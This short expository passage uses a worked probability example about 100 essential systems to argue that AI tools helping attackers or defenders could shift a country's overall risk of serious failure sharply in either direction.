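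Defenders have the same AI tools as attackers, but they have more to protect. Suppose a country depends on 100 essential systems, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. That chance rises to 87 percent if AI helps attackers enough to double each system's risk, and falls to 39 percent if AI helps defenders enough to halve it. The overall risk could change greatly in either direction while AI still needed people for most of the work in the economy.
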